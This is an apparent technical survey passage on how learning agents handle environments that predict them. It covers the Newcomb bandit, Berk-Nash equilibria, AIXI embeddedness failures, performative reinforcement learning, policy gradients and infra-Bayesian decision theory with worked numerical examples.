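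A wrong model can lower an agent's reward even if nobody predicts the agent. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when job offers are rare. Suppose good and bad months are equally common. In good months, 2% of workers lose their jobs and 80% of the unemployed get an offer. In bad months, the figures are 10% and 40%. Someone who turns down an offer has a 60% chance of getting another, but someone who has just lost a job has only a 47% chance. The worker combines both kinds of experience into one estimate between 47% and 60%. She therefore underestimates her chance of getting another offer if she turns one down and overestimates her chance of getting one if she loses her job, so she accepts wages she should reject.

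### The Newcomb bandit as a fixed bandit

Suppose an agent in the Newcomb bandit considers every fixed bandit in which the opaque box is full with probability x when the agent one-boxes and y when it two-boxes. In each model, one-boxing is worth 10x and two-boxing is worth 5 + 10y. In reality, both probabilities equal p, the probability that the agent's policy one-boxes.

| Policy | Best-fitting models | Is the policy optimal under them? |
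|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | y = 0, any x | Yes, if the agent believes x is at most ½ |
| p between 0 and 1 | x = y = p | No, two-boxing is better by 5 |
| p = 1 | x = 1, any y | Yes, if the agent believes y is at most ½ |

Always two-boxing and always one-boxing are therefore both Berk-Nash equilibria. The one-boxing equilibrium depends on the agent believing that the opaque box would be empty at least half the time if it took both boxes, which it never tests. K gives no weight to actions the policy never takes, so the data don't constrain this belief.

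To exclude equilibria of this kind, Esponda and Pouzo require the agent to take every action with at least a small probability ε, then let ε shrink to zero. They call the limit a perfect Berk-Nash equilibrium. In the bandit, an agent that must try both actions learns that x = y = p, so it two-boxes as often as it can. As ε shrinks, p goes to zero, and the only perfect equilibrium is to always two-box. This is also the only strongly ratifiable policy, while always one-boxing is only weakly ratifiable.

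An agent that understood cause and effect better would know that its choice can't change what is in the box, so it would consider only models with x = y. For this agent, always one-boxing isn't an equilibrium. After finding the box full every time, it would conclude that two-boxing yields 15, and switch. Its correct belief about causation would thus lead it to a policy that earns 5 per round, less than the 10 it would earn with the mistaken belief that supports one-boxing.

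### A wrong model that fits the data

In the coin example, the errors showed up in every run, but here the agent can't detect its mistake by checking its model against the data. At p = 0.01, the fixed model with x = y = 0.01 predicts exactly the averages that the agent sees, 0.1 for one-boxing and 5.1 for two-boxing. At p = 0, the best-fitting model that survives experimentation gives values of 0 and 5. More data from the same policy only make the agent more certain of its model. It never sees the steady reward of 10 that a policy of one-boxing would bring.

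Esponda and Pouzo call an agent's set of models *correctly specified given* a strategy if one of the models matches the true distribution when players use that strategy. By this definition, the set of fixed bandits is correctly specified given every p, even though no one bandit is right for all p.

Their example is a government that chooses how much inflation to aim for. Unemployment falls only if inflation is higher than the public expected, but the government thinks that inflation itself lowers unemployment. The government wants low inflation and low unemployment, and the public predicts its policy correctly.

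Suppose unemployment averages 5% when inflation matches expectations, and each percentage point of surprise inflation lowers it by half a point. The government wants to minimise the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. If the public expects 2.5% inflation, the government's data fit the rule "unemployment = 6.25 − 0.5 × inflation". Under this rule, the best choice is 2.5% inflation, which is what the public expected. The sum of squares is then 31.25, leaving out random shocks.

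The rule also implies that zero inflation would raise unemployment to 6.25%. That is true if zero inflation comes as a surprise. But if the government adopted a zero-inflation policy and the public expected it, unemployment would stay at 5% and the sum of squares would fall to 25. Random shocks to inflation don't help the government discover this, because they are also surprises and fit the rule.

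Esponda and Pouzo show that the equilibrium would be the same even if the government knew that only surprise inflation affects unemployment. The government would still aim for 2.5% as long as it treated the public's forecast as given. It therefore needs to understand both how inflation affects unemployment and how its policy affects the forecast.

A grain of truth would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the agent in the Newcomb bandit adds the true rule, that the box is full with probability p, to its hypotheses. If the agent always two-boxes, this rule and the fixed model with x = y = 0 make the same predictions, so it can't use its experience to distinguish them. This is consistent with the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which covers only predictions of what happens under the policy the agent follows.

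### What would reveal the error

The agent could find the error by comparing the results of the same action under different policies. Suppose it one-boxes in half of all rounds for a while, and later in a tenth of them. When it one-boxes, it finds the box full 50% of the time in the first period but only 10% of the time in the second. A fixed model implies the two rates should be the same. With 100 one-boxing rounds from each period, chance would almost never produce such a large gap.

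To make this comparison, the agent has to record which policy it was following when it received each reward. An ordinary table of action values doesn't include this information and blends rewards from different policies into one estimate. A drop in rewards could also have another cause, such as a box that is full less often over time, whatever the agent does. The agent could test for this by switching back and forth between policies and checking whether the rewards change with the policy. Once a learner settles on one policy, it no longer produces the variation this test needs.

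### Which of AIXI's failures can be proved?

AIXI, an ideal learner that no computer could run, is the standard example of an agent too large to fit inside its own hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove some of the failures that researchers commonly attribute to AIXI, using a variant called joint AIXI. The original AIXI predicts its observations given its actions, but doesn't model the actions themselves. Joint AIXI models actions and observations as one sequence, as if a single program had produced both, and predicts the next observation from everything so far, including its latest action.

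Each action therefore counts as evidence about which program is running. Wyeth and Hutter compare this to the action-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues. But joint AIXI's actions come from its own planning, which is too complex for any program on its list to reproduce, so the true source of the sequence is outside its models.

In the test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it chose. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI fails to learn even this simple rule. The probability it assigns to the full series of correct rewards falls towards zero, while for the original AIXI it stays above a fixed positive number.

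This result covers the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. The failure also depends on the fact that joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions the adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

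These proofs show that a learner can fail to learn a trivial rule when its models don't include the process that produces its own actions. This is a much narrower claim than the general view that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. The proofs don't show how often such failures would happen, and neither involves a predictor.

### Does learning require an exact simulation?

A reader who replied to Gelb's post questioned whether irreflexivity is a problem for learning. An agent can't simulate something more complex than itself, but it may not need to. In the reader's example, a learner has to find out which of two functions is assigning numbers to networks of points and links. One function gives the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. No known method can compute either number efficiently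 for large networks. But the learner can tell the functions apart by asking about a network of three points that are all linked, for which the first function gives 3 and the second gives 1. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole set of hypotheses, not on how hard each one is to compute.

Kosoy accepted the point but called it mostly immaterial. She argued that, outside contrived examples, a set of hypotheses is rarely feasible to learn if some of its members are infeasible to compute. She also finds it extremely implausible that anyone could, in practice, write down a set that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the real universe. Designers build learning algorithms because they don't already know what the agent will need to know, so they have to start with a very broad set of hypotheses.

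In the reader's example, the learner also can't always apply the rule it has identified. One question tells it which function it is dealing with, but it still can't work out the answer for a large network. An agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions usually needs those answers.

Kosoy's reply makes a strong case that an embedded agent will never have an exact model of its world, but it doesn't show that the agent needs one. In the Newcomb bandit, the agent only needs to know that the box is full with probability p, and can do this without simulating the predictor. This rule is far simpler than the predictor, and a small program could store it, but a learner that considers only fixed MDPs can't represent it.

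## Can ordinary reinforcement learning be repaired?

A learner that considers only fixed MDPs can't represent the rule that the box is full with probability p, but its designer may simply have given it the wrong MDP. When something outside the state affects the rewards, reinforcement learning researchers usually reformulate the problem until a standard method works. If reformulation also worked for predictors, an embedded agent would need a better description of its problem but not a new account of choice.

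A designer could add the predictor's belief to the state, let the agent choose between whole policies, correct the gradient it uses to update its policy, or have it learn how value depends on the policy. Each of these changes leads to one-boxing in some version of the Newcomb bandit.

### Adding the predictor's belief to the state

Suppose the predictor can't read the agent's policy and instead bases its prediction on the agent's past choices. It fills the box with probability m. After each round, m moves a fraction η of the way towards 1 if the agent one-boxed, or towards 0 if it two-boxed. If the state includes m, this is an ordinary MDP, because m and the action determine the next m and the probability of each reward.

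One-boxing earns the agent 5 less than two-boxing in the current round. But it leaves m higher by η than two-boxing would, which raises the reward in every later round, whatever the agent does then. This increase is multiplied by 1 − η each round and the agent discounts it by γ per round, so its total discounted value is 10ηγ / (1 − γ(1 − η)). That is more than 5 exactly when γ is above 1/(1 + η).

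| Weight η of the latest action | One-boxing is best if γ is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |

With η = 1, the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last action, so the only two states are a full box and an empty one. At γ = 0.9, Q-learning converges to values of 100 for one-boxing and 96 for two-boxing when the box is full, and 90 and 86 when it is empty, so the agent one-boxes in both states. With γ = 0, as in the original bandit, it would two-box in both.

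Patience may not be enough if the predictor weights all the agent's past actions equally. Each new action then affects the predictions less than the one before, and an agent with γ = 0.99 switches to two-boxing before round 200.

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) studies how far this approach extends. It considers environments that can react to the agent's entire history, and it measures success by average reward over an unlimited future, which makes the agent as patient as possible. It proves that for any countable list of environments, one policy achieves the best average reward in all of them if the agent can recover quickly from mistakes in each one. This means that after any k actions, an agent that starts acting optimally can catch up with one that always did, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k.

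The predictor with a fixed η passes this test. An agent that switches to one-boxing loses at most 10/η in expected reward while the predictor adjusts, no matter how long the agent two-boxed before. A predictor that averages the whole record fails because, after k rounds of two-boxing, the agent has to one-box for 9k rounds before the box is full 90% of the time.

Ryabko and Hutter give a counterexample to show why speed matters. Action a always gives a reward of 1. In one environment, action b never gives a reward. In the others, b gives a reward of 2 once the agent has taken a often enough and has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. To find out whether b will ever give a reward, the agent has to take it more times in a row than it has ever taken a, and it has to keep repeating this test because the required number of a actions could be any number. If b never gives a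 reward, the tests repeatedly pull the agent's average reward down to one half or less, when always choosing a would have averaged 1.

Adding the belief to the state fails if the agent's actions don't form the belief. A predictor that reads the agent's code or runs a copy of the agent has made its forecast before the round starts. Even if the agent could see m, two-boxing would be better by 5 at every m, however patient the agent was. The repair also fails if the agent acts only once. *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) lists a related condition for reinforcement learning to apply fully, which is that other agents can neither change nor observe the agent's learning algorithm and parameters.

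Self-driving cars fall between these cases. Other drivers' expectations of a car come from past actions, but mostly those of other cars in its fleet. A car that learns only from its own rewards is rewarded little for protecting the fleet's reputation. The repair could work if the company counts the whole fleet's rewards together and knows roughly what drivers remember and for how long. When the repair works, the agent is still learning action values in a fixed MDP, and the objection succeeds completely.

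### Treating whole policies as actions

A learner could instead treat each policy as one lever of a bandit. It follows a policy for a while, records the average reward and then tries another. In the Newcomb bandit, the levers p = 0, p = ½ and p = 1 give average rewards of 5, 7.5 and 10, so the learner settles on always one-boxing without needing any information about the predictor.

Formally, this is still learning action values in a fixed one-state MDP. But the MDP is fixed only because the designer redefined "action" to mean "policy". The repair therefore supports the claim that an embedded agent needs an explicit account of what it is choosing.

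It also scales poorly. An agent with |A| actions in each of |S| states has |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies. With 4 actions, going from 10 states to 20 raises the number of policies from about a million to about a trillion, but only doubles the number of action values. Deterministic policies may not be enough. In Death in Damascus, both deterministic policies earn 0 and a fair coin earns 5. If the learner tries probabilities in steps of 0.1, two actions and 10 states already give about 26 billion policies. A cleverer search can skip most of these, but probably not in every problem. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that finding the best policy to commit to in a multi-step game is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

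Each trial also has to last long enough for others to respond. Suppose the agent has two-boxed for a long time, and the predictor's forecast moves 10% of the way toward the agent's current policy after each round. A ten-round trial of one-boxing averages about 3.5 per round, which looks worse than the 5 from two-boxing, but a hundred-round trial averages 9. A car that chooses between careful and aggressive driving every morning has the same problem, because its trials are too short for other drivers to notice which policy it is trying.

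Finally, the predictor may respond to the procedure that picks the policy. Suppose the agent picks "always one-box" with probability q and "always two-box" otherwise. If the predictor responds to the policy picked, the rewards are 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. If it responds only to q, the rewards are 10q and 5 + 10q. The second case is the original Newcomb bandit with q in place of p, and a learner that compares the two policies will learn to two-box.

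Papers on policy-dependent environments usually make the more convenient assumption that the environment responds to the policy drawn, not to the probabilities q behind the draw. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) states this assumption explicitly for agents that draw a policy at random at the start of each episode. The assumption is reasonable if others learn about a policy by watching it in use, but less so if they have the source code of the whole learning system. The agent could then choose q deliberately, but the same question would arise about the procedure that chooses q.

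### The term that policy gradients leave out

The theorems of Bell and colleagues cover agents that learn action values. Policy gradient methods instead give the policy adjustable parameters θ and repeatedly change θ in the direction meant to increase the expected return. In the Newcomb bandit, the return rises with p and is highest at p = 1, but the standard policy gradient methods decrease p.

The reason lies in how they estimate the slope. The probability of a whole sequence of states and actions is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

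log P = log ρ(s₀) + Σ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here ρ gives the probability of the starting state. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, only the middle term contains θ, so the other two drop out when we differentiate. The agent can therefore improve its policy without a model of its environment. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the same simplification as treating everything except the policy as constant. In an NDP, the last term is log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, π_θ), which depends on θ. The rewards may depend on θ too.

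In the Newcomb bandit, we can write out the whole slope. Let Q₁ = 10p be the value of one-boxing and Q₂ = 5 + 10p the value of two-boxing. The policy is worth pQ₁ + (1 − p)Q₂, and by the product rule its slope is

(Q₁ − Q₂) + (p × dQ₁/dp + (1 − p) × dQ₂/dp) = −5 + 10 = 5

The action term is −5 because the agent leaves the transparent box behind more often. The response term is +10 because the predictor fills the opaque box more often. A standard policy gradient estimates only the action term, so it has the wrong sign at every p and pushes the agent towards always two-boxing, as value learning does.

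Leaving out the response term does less harm when the environment depends weakly on the policy. If the predictor fills the box with probability kp + (1 − k)/2, the response term is 10k. When k is below one half, the full slope is also negative, so the standard method changes the policy in the right direction.

### Stable and optimal points

The same term is missing in supervised learning, where a program learns to make predictions from examples. Researchers there study the problem under the name *performative prediction*. A model's predictions can change the data it later receives, for example when people act on a published forecast. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that result from its own use.

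A forecast can be accurate without being optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes work by Oesterheld and colleagues on a system whose forecasts influence the events they are about. Such a system can usually find a forecast that comes true, but it may still get a very bad score. Suppose forecasts of 50% and 100% would both be self-fulfilling. Under a common rule that penalises the squared error, the 50% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.25 and the 100% forecast has none. Checking only for accuracy gives the system no reason to switch from 50% to 100%.

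*Performative Reinforcement Learning* applied both ideas to MDPs and illustrated the difference with a one-state problem. If the agent takes action *a* with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for *a* and ½ + εθ for *b*, where ε is a small positive number. Always taking *b* is stable and gives an expected reward of ½. Taking *a* with probability ¼ gives ½ + ε/8, the maximum for any policy.

We can again split the slope into an action term, −2εθ, and a response term, ε(1 − 2θ). At the stable policy, θ = 0, the action term is zero but the response term is ε, so a small increase in θ would raise the expected reward. At the optimal policy, θ = ¼, the terms are −ε/2 and +ε/2, which cancel. In the Newcomb bandit the terms never cancel, so the optimal policy is at the end of the range of θ.

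The paper describes Bell and colleagues' setting as having no notion of equilibrium, because rewards and transitions there depend on the policy with some randomness. This seems mistaken, since strong ratifiability is such a notion and every continuous NDP has a strongly ratifiable policy. The paper also proves that an agent can reach a stable policy by taking small gradient steps in the current environment, though this requires stricter conditions than full retraining does. Small steps that leave out the response term can therefore end at the same policy as large ones, so the problem is not caused by optimising too far before looking at the environment again.

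### Estimating the response term

To follow the full slope, an agent has to find out how the environment reacts to changes in its policy. Chen and Huang's algorithm does this by picking a random direction in the space of policies and deploying two policies, one a small distance δ in that direction and one the same distance in the opposite direction. It then compares their average rewards, without needing a model of why they differ. In the Newcomb bandit at p = 0.5 with δ = 0.1, the two policies earn 8 and 7, and (8 − 7)/0.2 gives the correct slope of 5.

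This takes more data than the standard gradient. At p = 0.5, comparing the two actions takes about 18 rounds of each before the difference of 5 is three times its standard error. Reaching the same ratio for the policies p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 takes about 540 rounds of each. Policies that are further apart take fewer rounds to compare, but they give a less accurate slope if the value is a curved function of p.

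The algorithm then takes a small step towards a policy that, in each state, nearly always chooses the action with the highest estimated slope. The number of policies it has to evaluate grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for a final error of ε, so an error ten times smaller takes at least 10,000 times as many evaluations. Chen and Huang also assume that the environment responds smoothly and that the agent visits every state often enough under every policy.

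The entropy regulariser has to outweigh the environment's response, which can be a severe condition. For the Newcomb bandit, the paper's formula requires an entropy weight of about 57. With that weight, the best policy one-boxes only 52% of the time and earns 7.6 from the boxes, while the stable policy one-boxes 48% of the time and earns 7.4. The guarantee holds, but mostly because the entropy term makes any policy far from an even mix score poorly.

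The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The slope in the bandit is 5 everywhere, so an agent that follows it reaches p = 1 without any entropy term. In a simulation with a weight of 0.5, Chen and Huang found that their algorithm did better than repeated retraining, even when they left the entropy term out of the final score. According to Mandal, a second 2025 method, by Basu and colleagues, also aims for the optimal policy, and it too needs conditions on the environment or the form of the policy.

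Mandal also asks what kind of stability an agent can achieve when the environment's response may be discontinuous. He proves that a policy is a stationary point of the ordinary policy gradient, where no improvement is possible along the estimated slope, exactly when it is *locally stable*. A policy is locally stable if no change to it looks better when each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it now. *Global* stability also requires that no policy that would visit different states looks better. Mandal's algorithm produces a mixture of policies that approaches local stability in any environment, but in one of his examples every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount.

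Mixtures of policies can help when no single policy is stable. In the version of Death in Damascus where Death always goes to the likelier city, and to Damascus if both are equally likely, no policy is ratifiable. Suppose the agent switches at random between a fair coin and one that very slightly favours Aleppo. Death goes to Damascus when the agent uses the fair coin and to Aleppo when it uses the other, so neither city is safer on average, and the agent earns almost 5.

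But mixtures don't help in the Newcomb bandit. Whichever policy the agent draws, two-boxing would have earned 5 more reward in the environment that policy produced, so the only stable mixture is to always two-box. Mandal's result removes an assumption about the environment, but it doesn't bring the agent closer to the optimal policy.

The agent can also calculate the response term if it has a model of whoever is responding. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning call this *opponent shaping*. The agent assumes the other party is also learning, predicts how its own policy will change what the other party learns, and includes this effect in its slope.

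The result can depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose again that each update closes 10% of the gap between the predictor's forecast and the agent's policy. If the agent considers the reward after one update, the response term is 1 and the full slope is −4, so the agent moves towards two-boxing. After n updates the response term is 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which first exceeds 5 at n = 7, so an agent that looks at least seven updates ahead moves towards one-boxing.

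Both methods follow the slope of the policy's value, and action values give only part of that slope. These methods are still reinforcement learning in a broad sense, but they no longer learn action values in a fixed MDP. They also require the agent either to experiment on the people and systems around it or to have a good model of them.

### Learning value as a function of the policy

An agent could learn to predict the return of any policy, instead of testing neighbouring policies at every step. Policy evaluation networks and parameter-based value functions both do this with a neural network that takes a description of a policy as input. Researchers developed them to generalize from old policies to new ones in fixed MDPs, but the idea does not require a fixed environment.

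In the Newcomb bandit, suppose the agent finds that one-boxing with probability p = 0.2 earns 6 and with p = 0.4 earns 7. A straight line through these points correctly predicts 10 at p = 1, even though the agent has never one-boxed more than 40% of the time. With many states, extrapolating this way could let the agent try only a small fraction of the possible policies.

The saving depends on the environment responding in a regular way. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if p is above one half. The same two policies now earn 4 and 3, and a straight line through these values predicts 0 for always one-boxing, which actually earns 10. An agent that trusted this prediction would never try always one-boxing. Overestimates are easier to correct, because the agent will try the policy and see what it earns.

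The agent could learn the value of each action as a function of its policy, but it also has to use that function correctly. In the bandit, the action values are 10p and 5 + 10p. Both formulas are correct, but if the agent puts its current p into them and picks the better action, it two-boxes, because it is holding the environment's response fixed. It has to put each possible policy into the formulas, average the action values using that policy's probabilities, and compare the results.

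This repair keeps much of standard reinforcement learning, including neural networks trained on past returns. But the policy is now an input and the agent chooses by comparing policies, so it no longer learns action values in a fixed MDP. The repair needs samples from a sufficiently varied set of policies, taken after other agents have had time to respond to each one.

### Learners in environments that simulate them

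Alexander and colleagues ran standard learning algorithms in what they call *extended environments*. Such an environment can run the agent's program to compute what the agent would do after any history, including one that could never happen. NDPs are a narrower class because, in their terms, an NDP can run the program only to compute what the agent would do if its latest observation were different.

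One of their environments, Tempting Button, works much like Newcomb's problem. The agent moves through a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. Pushing a button earns 1 and not pushing it earns −1. In a room without a button, the agent's action doesn't affect the reward. Instead, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and gives −1 if the agent would push it and 1 if not. Always pushing averages −0.5 per turn and never pushing averages 0.5.

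Alexander and colleagues tested four algorithms for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, while A2C and PPO are policy gradient methods. An agent that pushes a share x of the buttons gets an average reward of 0.5 − x, so its score gives a rough estimate of how often it pushed.

| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Implied share of buttons pushed |
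|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | almost 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that tossed a coin, which would average 0. This is because pushing more often raises the average reward at a rate of 0.5 in rooms with a button and lowers it at a rate of 1.5 in the other rooms, and the algorithms respond only to the first effect. PPO's better score may only mean that it was slower to learn to push. These algorithms were standard when the paper appeared in 2021. Alexander and colleagues call their example environments far too simple to be good practical benchmarks.

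They also proposed a modification called the *reality check*. Before acting, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken the actions in its history. If so, it acts as the original agent would. If not, it treats the history as unreal and repeats its first action from then on. This makes no difference in an ordinary environment, because every history the agent meets there is real.

To test the reality check, Alexander and colleagues combined CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with two extended environments. One penalises the agent for acting differently from how it would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero. The other penalises it for acting differently from a copy with half its learning rate. DQN and PPO each played 10,000 episodes with and without the reality check, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They report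 that the reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both environments, and show the gains as learning curves.

The improvement probably comes from making the agent easier to simulate. In the first environment, the simulated copy eventually sees a history of actions that it would not have taken with zero rewards. It then freezes, and the environment rewards the real agent for repeating one action, which any standard algorithm can learn. The agent learns nothing about how its policy affects its rewards.

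For the same reason, the reality check can't help in Tempting Button or in any NDP. These environments change only the latest observation, so the earlier actions in the simulated history are all real. The agent passes its own check and behaves as it would have without the modification.

A follow-up paper, *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2022), instead proposes giving the agent more information. Its example is a hypothetical video-game guard whose training penalises it for reacting to certain players it can see but should ignore. Before the guard acts, a program works out what the guard would do if the player were invisible and adds that action to the guard's observation. The guard can then learn to copy this action except when the player is about to steal something valuable. Alexander and Pedersen argue informally that this makes the task close to an ordinary MDP, but they ran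 no experiments.

Their method suits the guard because its penalty depends on whether its real action matches the displayed one. In Tempting Button, the same display would show the agent in an empty room that it would have pushed a button. This would explain the penalty but give the agent no way to avoid it. In the next room with a button, pushing would still give the agent 2 more reward than not pushing. To stop pushing, the agent would have to count the rewards in the empty rooms as results of its policy in the rooms with buttons.

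## How does planning for the worst case over a set of models handle prediction?

Infra-Bayesianism, the response to misspecification that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, ranks whole policies instead of single actions. The agent keeps a set of models, finds each policy's lowest expected reward across them, and picks the policy with the highest minimum. On its own, this rule leads to two-boxing in the Newcomb bandit. The agent one-boxes only if the theory also assigns unlimited reward to any outcome in which the agent contradicts a prediction.

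### Sets of distributions

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, with at most 25 red ones. A Bayesian would choose a prior over the possible numbers of red balls. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead keep every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 0.25. These distributions form a *credal set*, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means it includes every mixture of its members. The agent has *Knightian uncertainty* over the set, which means it doesn't assign probabilities to the members.

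The *lower expectation* of a reward f over a credal set Ψ is the smallest expected reward that any member gives:

E_Ψ(f) = min E_μ(f), over all μ in Ψ

A ticket that pays $10 if the next ball is black has a lower expectation of $7.50, and the same ticket for red has a lower expectation of 0. Someone who holds both tickets is certain to get $10, which is more than the $7.50 sum of their lower expectations. Maximising lower expectation therefore favours hedging, because when bets fail under different models, one can make up for the other.

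A credal set can describe one feature of the world and leave everything else open. For example, the statement "Every second digit in this sequence is 0" corresponds to the set of all distributions under which it is true, however complicated the other digits are. The agent therefore doesn't need an exact model of its environment, as long as one of its partial descriptions is correct. A policy's real expected reward can't be lower than its lower expectation under a correct description, which is why such an agent refuses Omega's bet.

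Aryal and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can combine several partial descriptions. A *classical mixture* takes a weighted average of their lower expectations, as a Bayesian would, while a *Knightian mixture* pools all the models and takes the minimum expectation. If a policy has a lower expectation of 8 under one description and 2 under another, an equally weighted classical mixture values it at 5 and a Knightian mixture at 2.

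This choice matters a great deal for a description such as "anything can happen", under which every policy has a lower expectation of 0. In a classical mixture, the description scales down the value of every policy by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the decision. In a Knightian mixture, it reduces the value of every policy to 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. How cautious the agent is depends on what its designer pools and what the designer weights, which the theory leaves open.

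### Keeping the value of branches that didn't happen

Planning for the worst case causes problems when the agent learns something partway through a plan. Suppose an agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether a share price will rise or fall, and a fair coin is flipped. On heads, the agent gets 10 if the price falls and nothing if it rises. On tails, the agent can take a sure 4 or a bet that pays 10 if the price rises.

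| Plan for tails | Value if the price falls | Value if the price rises | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 4 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Take the bet | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The bet is the better plan because it pays in the case where heads would pay nothing. Suppose the coin lands tails. If the agent conditions each model on tails and ignores heads, the bet guarantees 0 and the sure payment guarantees 4, so the agent abandons its plan. A Bayesian with a single distribution wouldn't have this problem.

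Infra-Bayesianism avoids the reversal with *affine measures*. An affine measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, neither of them negative. It values a reward f at

λ × E_μ(f) + b

When the agent observes something, λ is multiplied by the probability of the observation, and the expected reward from the branches that the observation ruled out is added to the offset b. After tails, λ is ½ in both models. The offset is 5 if the price falls, because heads would have paid 10 half the time, and 0 if it rises. The bet is therefore worth 0 + 5 if the price falls and 5 + 0 if it rises, while the sure payment is worth 2 + 5 and 2 + 0. These are the values in the table, so the agent keeps to its plan.

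The agent then shifts and rescales all the values so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change how it ranks policies. If the set has only one member, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

This agreement between the agent's later choices and its original plan is called *dynamic consistency*. Alice aims for the same thing when she follows updateless decision theory and hides her low card. To achieve it, the agent has to know what it would have done, and what reward it would have received, in branches that never happened. A real agent, much smaller than its world, could probably only approximate this.

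### One model for each prediction

Suppose an agent in the Newcomb bandit has only two policies, always one-box and always two-box. It can't simulate the predictor, so it has Knightian uncertainty about the prediction and keeps one model in which the box is full and another in which it is empty. One-boxing earns 10 in the first model and 0 in the second, while two-boxing earns 15 and 5. The lower expectations are therefore 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, so the agent two-boxes. Like a causal decision theorist, it has treated the prediction as independent of its choice.

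Kosoy and Appel's remedy is an imaginary state of unlimited reward called *Nirvana*. Each model includes a prediction, and an agent that contradicts it goes to Nirvana.

| Policy | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 10 | unlimited | 10 |
| Always two-box | unlimited | 5 | 5 |

An infinite reward is never the minimum, so only the cases with a correct prediction affect the decision. The agent one-boxes because 10 is more than 5. If the predictor is as good as the model assumes, the agent never reaches Nirvana. The infinite rewards only rule out combinations of policy and prediction that can't occur.

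The construction assumes deterministic policies. A randomising agent needs random numbers that its environment can't foresee or tamper with, and an embedded agent may have no source of them. Infra-Bayesianism therefore treats the choice of a coin as an action and how it lands as an observation. In the bandit, the agent could choose a probability p of one-boxing from a menu, with one model for each p that the predictor might expect. When the predictor expects the p that the agent chooses, the policy is worth 5 + 5p, so the agent still picks p = 1. In Death in Damascus, the agent picks the fair coin by the same method, provided its models don't let Death foresee how the coin lands.

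A later, "fuzzy" version of the theory does not use infinite rewards. Its models can assign probabilities that add up to less than 1, and the missing probability represents a contradiction. The agent treats this missing probability as if it brought the best possible reward. The best possible reward in the bandit is 15, so 15 replaces "unlimited" in the table, and the lower expectations stay at 10 and 5.

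### Is this evidential decision theory in disguise?

An EDT agent that is certain the predictor never errs would compare the same two numbers, 10 and 5. Some readers have objected that the Nirvana construction merely hides this reasoning behind an infinite reward. Defenders of the theory accept that it agrees with EDT on Newcomb's problem, but point to cases where the two differ.

One is *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. Under EDT, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing, so you refuse. Causal decision theory gives the same answer.

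An infra-Bayesian agent has one model in which the predictor expected it to pay and another in which the predictor expected it to refuse. After the coin lands heads, the first model has an offset of $5,000, half of the $10,000 the agent would have received on tails, and the second has an offset of 0.

| Choice after heads | Predictor expected payment | Predictor expected refusal | Lower expectation |
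|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −50 + 5,000 = 4,950 | unlimited | 4,950 |
| Refuse | unlimited | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays, and it also refuses the termite blackmailer, whom an agent following EDT would pay. With a 1% chance of termites, a policy of refusing costs $10,000 on average, and one of paying costs $10,990, because it adds a $1,000 payment in the 99% of cases where the house is sound.

In both cases, the disagreement with EDT comes from the offset, which keeps the agent's perspective from before it observed anything. An agent that used EDT to choose its whole policy at that point would also pay the mugger and refuse the blackmailer. So the critics seem to be right about the Nirvana construction alone, but not about the theory as a whole.

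A related objection is that the construction adds nothing to what the modeller put in. Someone who knows that wrong predictions are impossible could cross out those cells by hand instead of making them infinitely valuable and then ignoring them. The fuzzy version partly answers this objection because it gives contradictions no probability, but the modeller still has to specify what counts as a contradiction.

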